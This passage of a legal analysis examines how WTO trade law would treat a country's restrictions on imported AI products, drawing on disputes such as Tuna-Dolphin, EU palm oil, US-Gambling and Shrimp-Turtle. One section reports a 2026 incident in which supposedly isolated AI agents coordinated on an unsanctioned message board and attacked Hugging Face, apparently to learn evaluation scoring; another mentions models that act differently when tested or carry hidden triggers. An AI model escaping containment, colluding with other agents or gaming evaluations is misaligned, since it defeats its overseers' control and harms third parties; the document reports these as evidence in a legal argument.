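*EC–Seal Products* also suggests that A's original country-based condition may fall outside the TBT Agreement. The EU banned seal products, with exceptions for indigenous hunts and for small hunts that manage marine resources. The panel treated the ban as a technical regulation because containing seal is a product characteristic. The Appellate Body considered the ban and its exceptions together and reversed this finding. Whether a company could sell a sealskin coat depended mainly on who had hunted the seal and why, which are not characteristics of the coat. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the EU had regulated a related production method, because the parties had barely argued the point.

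A's condition is even less related to the product. A scanner from B would become lawful in A on the day B obtained its certificate, even if the scanner and the way the developer makes it stayed the same.

B could reply that the EU chose palm oil because of forest statistics, which are not a characteristic of the fuel either. The palm oil panel accepted this, but reasoned that the statistics only helped identify a crop, and that being made from a particular crop is a characteristic of a fuel. B could argue that containing a model from B is likewise a characteristic. This argument is weak, because a fuel's raw material indicates something about its composition, whereas a model's country of origin does not indicate how well it detects tumours.

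A would gain little by winning this point, because its ban would still breach GATT Articles I and XI. B would lose some additional claims, such as a complaint that A gave no notice. The result could differ if A combined a safety test with a list of approved countries. A panel would then identify the measure's main features, and a substantial test could bring the whole measure under the TBT Agreement.

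### *US–Tuna II* and differing risks

Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement requires both national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment. Unlike GATT, the TBT Agreement has no separate list of general exceptions, so the Appellate Body has read some room for regulation into Article 2.1. A rule may disadvantage imports if the disadvantage stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction. A panel will check whether the regulator draws that distinction even-handedly.

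The long dispute over American tuna labels shows how demanding this can be. In the Eastern Tropical Pacific, west of Mexico and Central America, tuna often swim beneath dolphins. Some crews chase the dolphins to find the tuna, then close a large net around both. American law denied the "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught this way, even when an independent observer on the boat had seen no dolphin die. Mexico's fleet relied on this method, and large American retailers wanted tuna with the label, so Mexico brought a WTO complaint in 2008.

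In 2012 the Appellate Body ruled that the US dolphin-safe labelling rules were a technical regulation, even though Mexican companies could still sell unlabelled tuna in the United States, because the rules set the only terms on which anyone could claim that tuna was dolphin-safe. It accepted that the United States could discourage the chasing of dolphins. But fishing methods used in other oceans also killed dolphins, and tuna from those oceans could carry the label without anyone certifying that no dolphin had died. The Appellate Body concluded that the United States had not calibrated its rules to the risks of different fishing methods in different parts of the ocean, and that the rules therefore breached Article 2.1.

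In 2013 the United States began to require captains in every ocean to certify that no dolphin had been killed or seriously injured, but it still required independent observers mainly on large boats in the Eastern Tropical Pacific. In 2015 the Appellate Body found that this was not enough, partly because the rules did not ensure that other fisheries with comparably high risks would have observers. In 2016 the United States added training for captains, stricter tracking of the fish from boat to cannery, and broader powers to require observers in dangerous fisheries. In April 2017 an arbitrator allowed Mexico to retaliate by up to $163 million a year over the 2013 version. Six months later, however, a panel found the 2016 version properly calibrated, and the Appellate Body agreed in December 2018.

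The United States won without relaxing its rules for Mexico's fleet. It still barred the dolphin-safe label on tuna caught by chasing dolphins, and it kept the stricter checks in the Eastern Tropical Pacific. A could therefore argue that it may apply stricter checks to scanners from places where the risk is higher. It might send an inspector to witness the tests in B, where no regulator supervises developers, and accept developers' own records from C, where one does. A would need evidence that weak supervision leads to worse scanners. It would also have to tighten its checks on scanners from C if C's regulator proved careless.

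This argument supports different levels of checking, which are much less restrictive than A's original condition. Mexican tuna stayed on sale throughout the dispute, while A would exclude B's scanners. The American rules also depended on fishing method and ocean area, so a Mexican captain could qualify for the label by fishing differently. The developer in B cannot qualify for A's market by training its model differently.

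### What the palm oil panels required

The palm oil disputes concern the evidence behind a rule of this kind. Growing crops for fuel can displace food production, which may then move into forests and peatland, releasing the carbon stored there. This is called indirect land-use change. To limit it, the EU capped how much fuel from high-risk crops its member states could count towards their targets, and planned to lower the cap to zero by the end of 2030.

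The EU classed a crop as high-risk if its area worldwide was growing by more than 1% and 100,000 hectares a year, and if more than 10% of that growth, after some adjustments, was on carbon-rich land. For palm oil, the EU estimated that 45% of the growth was in forests and 23% on peatland. It multiplied the peatland figure by 2.6 because peat holds so much carbon. It then divided the total by 2.5, because oil palms yield more energy from the same land than crops such as soybeans:

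(45 + 2.6 × 23) ÷ 2.5 = 41.92%

Soybeans came next, at 8%, so palm oil was the only crop above the threshold. The EU had calculated that at about 14%, the emissions from clearing land would cancel out the benefit of replacing fossil fuel. It cut this figure by 30% as a precaution, giving a threshold of about 10%.

Malaysia challenged almost every part of this calculation. For example, it pointed out that the EU looked at the share of growth on carbon-rich land, although the total area under soybeans was growing about 4.5 times as fast as the area under oil palms. The WTO panel declined to settle the scientific debate and asked only whether the EU had a reasonable basis for its choices. It found that the EU did, because the formula was meant to predict what would happen if demand for each crop rose. The panel also accepted the 30% reduction, because WTO members may choose how much protection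 they want.

The EU lost on Article 2.1 because of how it ran the scheme. Its data covered 2008 to 2016. Its own law required a review by 30 June 2021, but the review had still not taken place when the parties made their last submissions. The EU blamed the COVID-19 pandemic but did not explain how it had prevented the review. The panel held that a government that relies on past data to deal with future risks must check the data regularly and on time. It reached this conclusion even though palm oil would have remained the only high-risk crop under many of the figures that Malaysia preferred.

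The panel also criticised the EU's exemption for individual consignments of low-risk fuel. The conditions were so vague that producers could not use the exemption when the cap first applied. Producers that raised their yields could certify the extra crop for only ten years. The limit particularly disadvantaged growers of oil palms, which take about four years to bear fruit and were the only perennial crop on the EU's list.

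One panelist would have gone further and found an element of protectionism in the policy, giving more weight to a 2017 European Parliament resolution that favoured oils from "domestically cultivated rape and sunflower seeds". The panelist also thought it arbitrary to single out palm oil when soybeans seemed to pose a similar risk.

The WTO published a separate report on Indonesia's complaint, *European Union* (2025), on 10 January 2025. According to Palm Oil Magazine's *WTO Supports Indonesia* (2025), that panel also found a breach of Article 2.1 because the EU had not reviewed its data in time. Argus Media's *WTO asks EU again to adjust RED II delegated act* (2025) reports that the EU had to amend the legislation containing the detailed rules. WTO members adopted the report on 24 February 2025, according to Climate Case Chart. In *EU–Palm Oil*, Shimizu (2026) concludes that future climate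 measures are now less likely to fail if the government can show some rational basis for them, and expects the rulings to constrain EU regulations whose detailed rules are prone to delay.

### Setting a risk threshold for AI

AI rules also rely on indirect measures of risk, such as the computation threshold that Trager and colleagues suggest for licences. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, though the computation itself is not dangerous.

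If A applied such a threshold to models inside goods, then under the palm oil reports it would not have to prove exactly how much danger each additional operation creates. It could act while the science was still uncertain and set the threshold somewhat low as a precaution. But A would need some evidence that the models above its threshold were riskier than those below it, especially if most of the models above it were foreign.

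The duty to review data could be more demanding for AI than for farming, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. A threshold that was sensible in 2024 may miss small models that have since become dangerous and still burden large ones that have proved harmless. If A's law provides for an annual review, A should carry it out each year. A would struggle to defend an old threshold by saying that its staff were too busy to look at new evidence.

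A should also give developers a workable way to show that a model is safe even though it exceeds the threshold. Before the rule takes effect, A should publish the tests and the evidence it will accept. It should avoid conditions that established companies can meet much more easily than newcomers, such as ten years of operation under an approved regulator. The AI Act has a similar exemption, which lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it.

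A could try to justify using the lack of an AI law in B as its measure of risk by showing that developers without a regulator sell defective scanners more often. If the data supported this, A would have a reasonable basis for checking B's scanners more closely. But the palm oil panel criticised the EU for an exemption that producers could not use, and A's country-based condition has no exemption for careful developers.

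### Restrictions, standards and equivalent rules

Article 2.2 forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, taking account of the risks of failing to achieve it. Legitimate aims include national security, the protection of human health and safety, and the prevention of deceptive practices. The analysis resembles the necessity test under the general exceptions, but here the complaining government has to prove its case. Malaysia proposed six alternatives to the EU's biofuel rules, including import quotas and certification by public authorities or private organisations, and the panel rejected all of them. B would have a better alternative to propose if A's condition were based on country, because A could test the scanners themselves. If A instead applied a scanner test to everyone, B would have to propose another test that protected patients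 just as well but was easier to pass or cheaper to run.

Article 2.4 requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. Under Article 2.5, a safety rule that follows such a standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another government can try to prove otherwise. For AI, most of these standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). By August 2025, the committee had published 37 standards and was working on another 47. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks.

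A could use these standards to inspect a developer's safety practices, but they do not set the proportion of tumours that a scanner may miss or define when a model is too dangerous to sell. Malaysia had a similar difficulty when it relied on four ISO standards for assessing environmental effects. Malaysia itself said they excluded indirect land-use change, the risk that the EU wanted to reduce, and the panel rejected the claim. A general standard on AI management is therefore unlikely to prevent A from writing its own test for dangerous abilities. But the duty continues after A adopts the test, so A would have to reconsider it if a suitable international standard appeared later.

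*US–Tuna II* also poses a problem for Trager and colleagues' suggestion that their proposed International AI Organization could supply international standards for the purposes of the TBT Agreement. Mexico had asked the Appellate Body to recognise a regional treaty's dolphin-safe definition as an international standard. The Appellate Body refused because the treaty's members could decide whom to invite and membership was not open to every WTO member. If the International AI Organization admitted only governments that its existing members approved, its standards would probably not count as international standards either. It could avoid this by letting every WTO member help write the standards, including members that did not yet qualify for a certificate.

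Article 2.7 is the closest the agreement comes to calling for A to judge other countries' laws. Under it, governments are to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign technical regulations as equivalent to their own, if those regulations adequately achieve the same objectives. For example, A could decide that a scanner that meets C's safety rules need not also meet A's. That decision would give C's manufacturers another way into A's market, but it would not justify excluding a scanner from B that meets A's own rules. Mutual recognition agreements between governments raise further questions of equal treatment.

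### Who does the testing, and who hears about the rule?

A fair safety test can still keep foreign products out if their manufacturers cannot get the test done, so Article 5 covers the procedures a government uses to check that products comply. A must give B's manufacturers access to testing on terms no less favourable than those for its own manufacturers or C's, and the procedure may not be stricter than A needs to be confident that products comply. A must also complete the procedure as quickly as it can and protect confidential information about imports as well as it protects information about domestic products. Confidentiality matters a great deal to an AI developer that has to show inspectors its source code or weights. In the palm oil dispute, the EU breached Article 5 because problems with its low-risk certification created an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

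Article 6 requires A to accept the results of foreign testing bodies whenever possible, provided it is satisfied that their procedures give as much assurance as its own. A may first check whether a laboratory in B is competent, and it can take accreditation as evidence. A would find it harder to justify refusing a competent laboratory's report merely because B has no AI law. However, the agreement only encourages governments to let foreign laboratories certify products under the importing country's rules, so B cannot insist that A give its laboratories this role.

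A must also warn other governments if a proposed rule may significantly affect trade and does not follow a relevant international standard. Article 2.9 requires A to publish an early notice, notify the WTO, allow reasonable time for comments and take those comments into account. The WTO's TBT Committee, in which all members take part, recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments. If an urgent safety or security problem arises, A can act first and notify afterwards. The EU did not notify its biofuel limits, which it did not consider technical regulations, and lost on this point as well. A should therefore notify its AI rule even if it is unsure whether the rule is a technical regulation.

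By June 2025, governments had used this system to notify more than 500 measures on digital products, from drones and connected devices to AI. When written comments are not enough, a government can raise a "specific trade concern" in the TBT Committee, and by then governments had raised about 50 over digital products. The committee cannot order anyone to change a law, but a government can explain its objections there while a draft can still be changed.

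### The EU AI Act as an example

The EU AI Act is the most important test of these rules so far. It mainly regulates products, although it also closely regulates how developers work. It bans some uses of AI and regulates others as "high-risk". A medical scanner with a built-in model is high-risk if the model is a safety component and EU law on medical devices requires an outside body to assess the scanner.

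The developer in B would have to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its training data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. It would also have to ensure suitable accuracy and cybersecurity, put the scanner through the required assessment and appoint a representative in the EU. Sekine warns that the duty to run a quality management system may be an onerous barrier to the EU market. But these duties also apply to European developers, and none depends on B having an AI law.

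The Act does make one important distinction by country. A testing body outside the EU may certify products only if its home country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements, so even a competent laboratory in B cannot qualify without such an agreement. The developer can still have its scanner assessed by a body in the EU. The rule is much easier to defend than A's condition because it may add cost and delay but does not exclude the scanner.

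The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the original text, most of the remaining rules apply from August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products such as scanners apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses, such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under either timetable, the developer in B still has time to prepare its scanner.

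Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, argues that the EU's AI Act is a technical regulation and that its bans may conflict with WTO law by restricting market access and discriminating between like products. For example, the Act forbids systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A foreign manufacturer could complain that its camera for measuring enthusiasm in meetings is banned while a like camera for preventing accidents is permitted. The EU would answer that the distinction depends on the camera's purpose and applies to European manufacturers too. This is a good answer under Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement, but the manufacturer's government could still argue under Article 2.2 that the EU could protect employees without a complete ban.

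The EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee in November 2021, and China raised a specific trade concern in March 2022. China thought the definition of an AI system was too broad and objected to giving authorities access to source code. In later meetings it also questioned the assessment procedures and the size of the penalties. The EU replied that its definition drew on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and that authorities would have to give reasons before seeing source code. The final Act still lets authorities see source code, but only if other tests and records have proved insufficient.

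## Can the dangers of AI justify a restriction under the general exceptions?

A's country-based condition would breach several duties under GATT and, where it blocks remote access, under GATS. A would then have to defend it under the general exceptions by showing that it serves one of the listed aims and, for the aims that best fit AI, that it is "necessary" to achieve them. If A succeeded, a panel would then examine under the chapeau whether A discriminates unjustifiably between countries.

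### The listed aims

Neither treaty's list mentions AI, so A would have to fit its concerns under older headings:

| Aim | Goods | Services | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public morals | GATT XX(a) | GATS XIV(a) | Software for racial profiling |
| Public order | Not listed | GATS XIV(a) | A model that helps criminals attack hospital computers |
| Life or health | GATT XX(b) | GATS XIV(b) | A scanner that misses tumours |
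| Compliance with other laws | GATT XX(d) | GATS XIV(c) | Enforcement of A's own AI safety law |

The exception for protecting life and health is the most natural fit. It clearly covers a defective scanner, and it should also cover a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen, although in that case the harm depends on what the user does.

The public order exception appears only in GATS, and a footnote limits it to a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. General unease about AI would not meet that standard, so A would have to identify the threat and the kind of model that poses it. If a panel classified downloaded weights as goods, A could not invoke the exception for them.

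Panels define public morals as a community's standards of right and wrong conduct, and they let each government apply its own values. In *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, Shang and Du use the public morals exception to defend trade sanctions over AI, such as import bans on apps that a foreign government uses for surveillance. They propose that a panel ask whether the concern really exists in the importing society and whether that society regards it as a moral one. A constitution or parliamentary records could serve as evidence. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021) likewise argues that panels could let the meaning of the GATS exceptions evolve to cover concerns such as discriminatory algorithms. An importing country would probably have little trouble finding a suitable aim. But Shang and Du conclude that AI sanctions are defensible only on the assumption that they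 are also necessary, which is much harder to show.

The exception for securing compliance with other laws seems to fit A's case, since the GATS version expressly includes laws on safety, privacy and deceptive practices. However, the law being enforced must itself be consistent with WTO rules, so A cannot justify its country-based condition by citing that same condition as the law it is enforcing. In *Mexico–Soft Drinks* (2006), the Appellate Body held that the GATT exception covers the defending government's own laws, not another government's international obligations. A may therefore stop scanners at the border if they fail its safety law, but it cannot easily use this exception to exclude a compliant scanner on the ground that B has not passed a similar law.

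### Proving that safety is the real aim

A panel will not simply accept A's description of its own motives, as the United States learned in January 2026 when a panel ruled on the clean energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act. The Act gave renewable energy projects a basic credit and added a bonus if they used American steel, iron and components. Galbraith and Wu (2026) report in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* that the United States did not contest that the bonus was a prohibited subsidy. It argued only that the bonus protected American morals from forced labour, theft and unfair competition in China's renewable energy industry.

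The panel had to decide how closely to examine that claim. Under a lenient test, the bonus only had to be "not incapable" of protecting morals. The panel instead looked for the bonus's actual aim in the law's text, history and expected operation. It accepted that forced labour and theft were moral concerns but found no sign that Congress had designed the bonus to address them. The law did not mention morals. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) adds that the officials who promoted it, including the Treasury Secretary, had spoken of energy security, supply chains and manufacturing. A project built with Chinese steel still received the basic credit, and one built with steel from an American ally also lost the bonus. The panel rejected the defence without reaching the necessity test.

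The United States had argued, in USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2025), that it was "hypocritical" for China to attack these measures while continuing its own non-market policies. The panel was more interested in whether the United States was consistent. It noted that the United States had itself pursued dominance in energy, AI and semiconductors, and doubted that American society regarded all such conduct as immoral. The United States appealed in February 2026, but the Appellate Body cannot hear the case, so the ruling's status remains unresolved. Another panel could still find the ruling's reasoning persuasive.

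A should therefore explain in the law itself what the danger is, and collect its evidence before it legislates. In *Colombia–Textiles*, as Naidu recounts, a panel gave little weight to official statements made after the dispute began. If A's industry minister promises parliament that the condition will help local AI companies grow, B will cite the speech against the condition. The export ban in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would be difficult to defend for a similar reason, because the foreign laws it demands go far beyond safety.

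A would also do better to rely on the exception for life and health than on the one for public morals. Naidu cites Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, who thought the United States would have had a more plausible case if it had relied on health or the conservation of natural resources. With a health defence, A would not have to prove that its citizens find careless AI development immoral, or explain why its own developers are in the same race.

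Even a genuine aim needs some connection with the products that A restricts. In 2018 the United States imposed extra tariffs on Chinese goods in response to what it called the theft and forced transfer of American technology. The panel in *US–Tariff Measures* (2020) accepted that rules against theft could in principle express public morals. But it rejected the defence because the United States had not shown how taxing the goods it had chosen would protect those morals.

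A's ban on chips has the same defect, since it punishes B's chipmakers for a gap in B's rules on models. Trager and colleagues' supply-chain ban would raise this problem for thousands of products. A ban on the model itself is much more clearly connected to safety.

### *US–Gambling* and the necessity test

The best guide to the necessity test is a dispute over online betting. Companies in Antigua and Barbuda took bets from Americans over the internet. The United States prohibited this under three federal statutes, one of which was the Wire Act. Antigua argued that the United States had committed in its GATS schedule to open its market to such services.

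In 2005 the Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding that the ban was a quota of zero. It drew support from the guidelines that governments used in 1993 to write their schedules, which listed nationality requirements for suppliers as an example of a zero quota. This example supports B's case against A more strongly than it supported Antigua's, because the American laws did not mention nationality.

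In its defence, the United States argued that remote gambling threatened public morals and public order. It pointed to money laundering, fraud, gambling by children, compulsive gambling and organised crime. The panel found evidence linking remote gambling to each of these except organised crime, for which it had seen nothing concrete.

The Appellate Body decided whether the laws were necessary by weighing the factors that Trager and colleagues list in their legal appendix: the importance of the interest, the measure's contribution to it, the measure's effect on trade, and the alternatives. According to the WTO's report of the ruling, a measure must be much closer to indispensable than to merely helpful, though it does not have to be indispensable.

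The burden of proof moves between the two governments. A would have to present evidence that its condition was necessary. B would then have to name an alternative, since A would not have to identify and refute every possible one. A would then have to show that B's alternative was not "reasonably available", either because it would not give A the protection it wants or because it was merely theoretical, prohibitively expensive or technically too difficult.

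*United States*, a commentary on the gambling ruling, finds an apparent contradiction in the necessity test. There is certainly a tension, because if A may insist on any level of protection and every alternative must achieve that level, it is unclear what remains for a panel to weigh. In practice, A's choice of level carries great weight, and most of the argument is about whether an alternative would achieve it.

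The panel had ruled against the United States for not consulting Antigua before banning remote gambling. The Appellate Body reversed this, reasoning that nobody can compare a ban with talks whose outcome is unknown. Antigua had proposed no other measure that dealt with the particular dangers of such gambling, including its speed and anonymity, so the United States passed the necessity test. Likewise, if A failed to negotiate with B, that would not by itself make A's condition unnecessary, though it could count against A under the chapeau.

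The rest of its defence succeeded, but the United States nevertheless lost because it had not shown, as the chapeau required, that it treated foreign and American companies alike. Another statute, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races by telephone or online. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the Act actually allowed this.

A cannot simply copy that defence. Because the American laws applied to every country, the United States did not need to show that Antiguan betting was especially dangerous. A objects to the country of origin, so it needs evidence about models from B.

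### How much must A prove?

The asbestos dispute helps A with the standard of proof. After finding that Canada had not proved the fibres to be like products, the Appellate Body also considered whether the French ban was necessary to protect health. Canada argued that the panel should have put a number on the risk. The Appellate Body held that a risk could be described in words or in numbers, and that France was entitled to choose to halt asbestos-related disease altogether.

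Canada proposed "controlled use", meaning safe working practices, as an alternative to a ban. The Appellate Body rejected it because the evidence suggested that some workers would still face a significant risk, and the practices' effectiveness was especially doubtful for builders and people doing home repairs. France did not have to accept an alternative that would continue the risk it wanted to halt. According to the WTO's report of the ruling, the Appellate Body added that governments may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources.

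A could therefore decide to accept almost no risk of a model helping someone cause a pandemic. It could rely on respected scientists who take that danger seriously, even if most of their colleagues did not. But France restricted asbestos from every country. If A lets its own developers sell equally capable models after a few routine checks, B will argue that A's real level of protection is much lower than it announces. The Appellate Body had already suggested in *Korea–Beef* that how a government handles the same problem elsewhere in its market can help show what alternatives it has.

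It is harder for A to show that its condition helps to prevent a disaster that has never happened. For this, A could rely on *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres*. Retreaded tyres are used tyres with a new tread, and they become waste sooner than new ones. Mosquitoes that spread dengue breed in the water that collects in discarded tyres, and burning tyres give off toxic smoke. Brazil banned imports of retreads, except from some members of MERCOSUR, the South American trade bloc. According to the environmental law portal InforMEA, the European Communities complained that this exception was discriminatory.

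Brazil could not measure how many illnesses its import ban had prevented, and in *Brazil* (WTO, 2007) the Appellate Body did not require it to. A government may rely on projections, or on reasoning from hypotheses that it has tested and supported with enough evidence. The Appellate Body gave climate policy as an example of action whose results take time to appear. However, it expected a measure as restrictive as an import ban to make a material contribution to its aim. It found Brazil's ban necessary because the proposed alternatives, such as landfill and incineration, had risks or costs. Brazil still lost under the chapeau because of the ban's MERCOSUR exception.

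Brazil's argument that fewer imported retreads would mean fewer discarded tyres was short and easy to check. A would have to argue that some models can do great harm, that good supervision makes this less likely, that developers in countries without a safety law take fewer precautions, and that keeping out their models makes people in A safer. The evidence for the first two claims is much better than for the others. The last claim is especially weak for models whose weights are free to download, because a ban will mostly affect people who obey it unless A can block the downloads.

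### Evidence of harm from AI

A could use ordinary evidence to show ordinary harms. If scanners from developers that no regulator oversees missed more tumours, hospital records would show it, and a panel could consult radiologists and statisticians, as the asbestos panel consulted four scientific experts.

A panel is unlikely to demand proof of a past catastrophe before taking catastrophic risk seriously. It might accept experiments in which models gave real help with a dangerous task, along with evidence that people outside the laboratory could get the same help. Records of models escaping their developers' controls would also be useful. Expert surveys would help A show that respected scientists share its concern, but they provide little evidence of how the harm would happen or whether A's condition would prevent it.

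A serious incident in July 2026 shows both the strength and the limits of such evidence. During a test of their hacking abilities, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

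This incident is much stronger evidence than a thought experiment about superintelligence, because the agents attacked a real company and their developer had failed to contain them. A could reasonably cite it to show that loss of control is a present danger and that a developer's assurances are not enough.

The incident gives much less support to a condition based on country. OpenAI is an American company and one of the best-resourced AI developers, so the incident does not show that danger comes mainly from obscure developers in lax jurisdictions. A could answer that the United States has no federal law requiring the government to approve AI products before release, and that its condition is meant to penalise this kind of gap. But one incident cannot show that an approval law would have prevented the attack, and A would need to compare developers in countries with and without such laws.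 An import ban would not have protected Hugging Face either, because the agents were still being tested and could attack a computer over the internet without being approved for sale in A.

A could argue that the ban would put pressure on the United States to regulate, making such attacks less likely. The ban could contribute in this way only if the American government changed its laws in response and the new laws worked. The argument also raises the question of how far A may use access to its market to influence other countries' laws.

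### The argument from precaution

Some lawyers would say that A should not have to wait for better evidence. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that governments have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay preventive measures when the harm could be serious and irreversible.

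They accept that scientists disagree on the probability of extinction, and that most of the experts who warn of it do not claim it is likely, but argue that the potential loss is so great that even a small or unknown probability warrants action. They also cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

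This is a good argument for taking the risk seriously, and it is consistent with *EC–Asbestos*, where the Appellate Body did not require a risk to be quantified or supported by majority scientific opinion. It would help A show that its aim is important. But the legal status of the precautionary principle is uncertain. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the Appellate Body declined to decide whether it was a general principle of international law, and held that it did not override the duty to base food safety rules on a risk assessment.

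The argument also does not establish which measure A should choose. A could respond to a duty to regulate AI by licensing its own developers, testing every model on its market or negotiating a treaty. If an unknown chance of extinction were enough to justify any restriction, A would have the same reason to ban its own most capable models, which could be as dangerous as B's. Precaution can excuse A from proving exactly how large the danger is, but A must still explain why banning a careful developer in B would reduce it.

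### Testing and inspection as alternatives

The most obvious alternative B could propose is for A to test each model and admit those that pass. This is a strong alternative for the scanner, because A can count the scanner's mistakes on a standard set of images and repeat the test after every update.

Testing is less reliable for a powerful general-purpose model. A tester can try only some of the questions that users might ask, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Someone could also have tampered with its training so that it behaves harmfully only in response to a secret phrase. An inspector who oversaw the training might learn who had access to the model, and whether the developer had corrected a dangerous behaviour or merely taught the model to pass the test.

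A could therefore argue that testing, like the "controlled use" of asbestos, would leave a significant part of the risk in place. This would probably be A's best argument on necessity. Experts disagree on how to check an AI system. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* reports that some want regulators to inspect algorithms, others doubt that source code reveals how a system will behave in every situation, and others would look at how developers assemble their data. It concludes that panels will find it very difficult to identify the least restrictive way of achieving a government's aims. When the technical evidence is so unsettled, a panel might well let A require more than a test.

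B could then propose a firm-based condition, under which A's inspectors would examine the training records, interview staff and return after major updates. This would give A most of what it says it wants from a regulator in B.

A might object that foreign inspections are expensive and that a short visit cannot replace a regulator who watches a developer throughout the year. The cost is unlikely to persuade a panel, since A could charge the developer a fee and presumably employs people who supervise its own companies. The need for continuous supervision is a better objection, but the developer could offer to let inspectors stay on site or to hire an auditor whom A trusts. A would then have to explain why that was inadequate.

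A would have a much stronger case if B's government prohibited foreign inspections or forced developers to conceal their training records. Inspection would then not be reasonably available, and A might have no way to check the most dangerous models. But A's justification for excluding them would be that it could not verify their safety, so it should admit them as soon as B allowed adequate inspections, even if B still had no AI law.

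Trager and colleagues' proposed scheme has the same difficulty. Agreed international standards would help participating governments show that their import ban served a real safety aim. But certifying countries instead of companies to spare laboratories from international inspectors is much harder to justify when a developer outside the scheme is willing to let inspectors in.

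## How far may an importer insist that other countries adopt comparable rules?

Even if A persuades a panel that its country-based condition protects life and health, and that no test or inspection would protect them equally well, it must still satisfy the chapeau, where the American gambling laws and Brazil's tyre ban failed. The most useful precedent for A is a dispute over shrimp, because the United States admitted shrimp only from countries whose turtle protection it had approved.

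### What the chapeau forbids

Under the chapeau of GATT Article XX, a government may not apply a measure in a way that causes "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" or amounts to a disguised restriction on trade. The GATS version refers to "like conditions", but the difference does not appear to matter.

Discrimination under the chapeau has three elements. A must apply the measure in a way that discriminates between countries, the discrimination must be arbitrary or unjustifiable, and the relevant conditions must be the same in those countries. The countries can be two exporting countries, such as B and C, or an exporting country and A itself. A panel will therefore look at how A treats its own developers as well as C's.

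In its 1998 shrimp report, the WTO Appellate Body described the chapeau as an expression of good faith. A government has a legal right to use the exceptions, but abusing them deprives other governments of their rights under the rest of GATT. Panels have to balance these rights, and the Appellate Body said the balance shifts with the type of measure and the facts. It offered no formula, so A has to learn from the mistakes of other governments.

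In the shrimp dispute, the United States argued that discrimination is justifiable if it follows from the measure's legitimate aim. The Appellate Body disagreed, because a panel has already considered the aim before it reaches the chapeau. In *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres*, however, the Appellate Body treated the reason for the discrimination as central. Brazil had exempted its MERCOSUR partners to comply with a ruling by a MERCOSUR tribunal. That reason had nothing to do with dengue or toxic smoke, so the exemption was unjustifiable. Together, these rulings mean that A needs a safety reason for treating B differently from C, and also has to run its scheme fairly.

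### The American shrimp ban

Shrimp trawlers often catch sea turtles in the nets they tow, and the turtles drown. A turtle excluder device (TED) is a grid with an escape hatch that lets turtles out of the net while the shrimp stay in. In 1987 the United States issued rules requiring its own trawlers to use TEDs or shorten their tows in areas where many turtles were dying, and it later made the rules stricter.

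In 1989 Congress extended this policy to imports in a law known as Section 609. According to the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 1998* (2000), the law banned imports of shrimp caught with gear that could harm sea turtles, unless the United States had certified the country that caught it. A country could qualify if its fishing did not threaten turtles, for example because it fished only in waters without them. Otherwise it needed a turtle protection programme comparable to the American one, and its boats could not accidentally catch turtles at a higher rate than American boats.

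The State Department at first applied the law to 14 countries in and around the Caribbean and gave them three years to adapt. In December 1995 the US Court of International Trade ruled that the law covered the whole world and ordered the department to enforce it everywhere by 1 May 1996. The department wanted to admit shrimp from uncertified countries if the exporter declared that the boat had used a TED, but in October 1996 the same court ruled this illegal. An appeals court set that decision aside in June 1998, but the United States went on refusing such shrimp while the WTO case continued.

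India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand brought the case. The panel found that the ban breached GATT Article XI:1 and that the exceptions did not cover it. In the panel's view, a government threatens the multilateral trading system if it makes access to its market depend on other countries adopting its policies. A's condition would have failed the same test.

The Appellate Body reversed this part of the ruling, reasoning that many measures covered by the listed exceptions require exporting countries to comply with a policy the importer has chosen. If this alone made a measure unlawful, the exceptions would be almost useless. When Malaysia later dismissed the passage as a side remark, the Appellate Body replied that it was central to its ruling. A can therefore argue that WTO law does not rule out a country-based condition in principle.

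The United States also reached the chapeau more easily than A would. It relied on GATT Article XX(g), which covers the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. The Appellate Body accepted that these include living species, since species can run out too, although the complaining governments had said the term meant things like minerals. The United States had to show only that its ban was "relating to" conservation and that it also restricted its own shrimpers, not that the ban was necessary. A cannot use this exception to protect hospital patients or computer networks, so it would have to prove necessity before reaching the chapeau.

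### Why the ban failed in 1998

The Appellate Body accepted that the ban served a valid aim and that its general design was reasonable, but it objected to the way the United States applied it.

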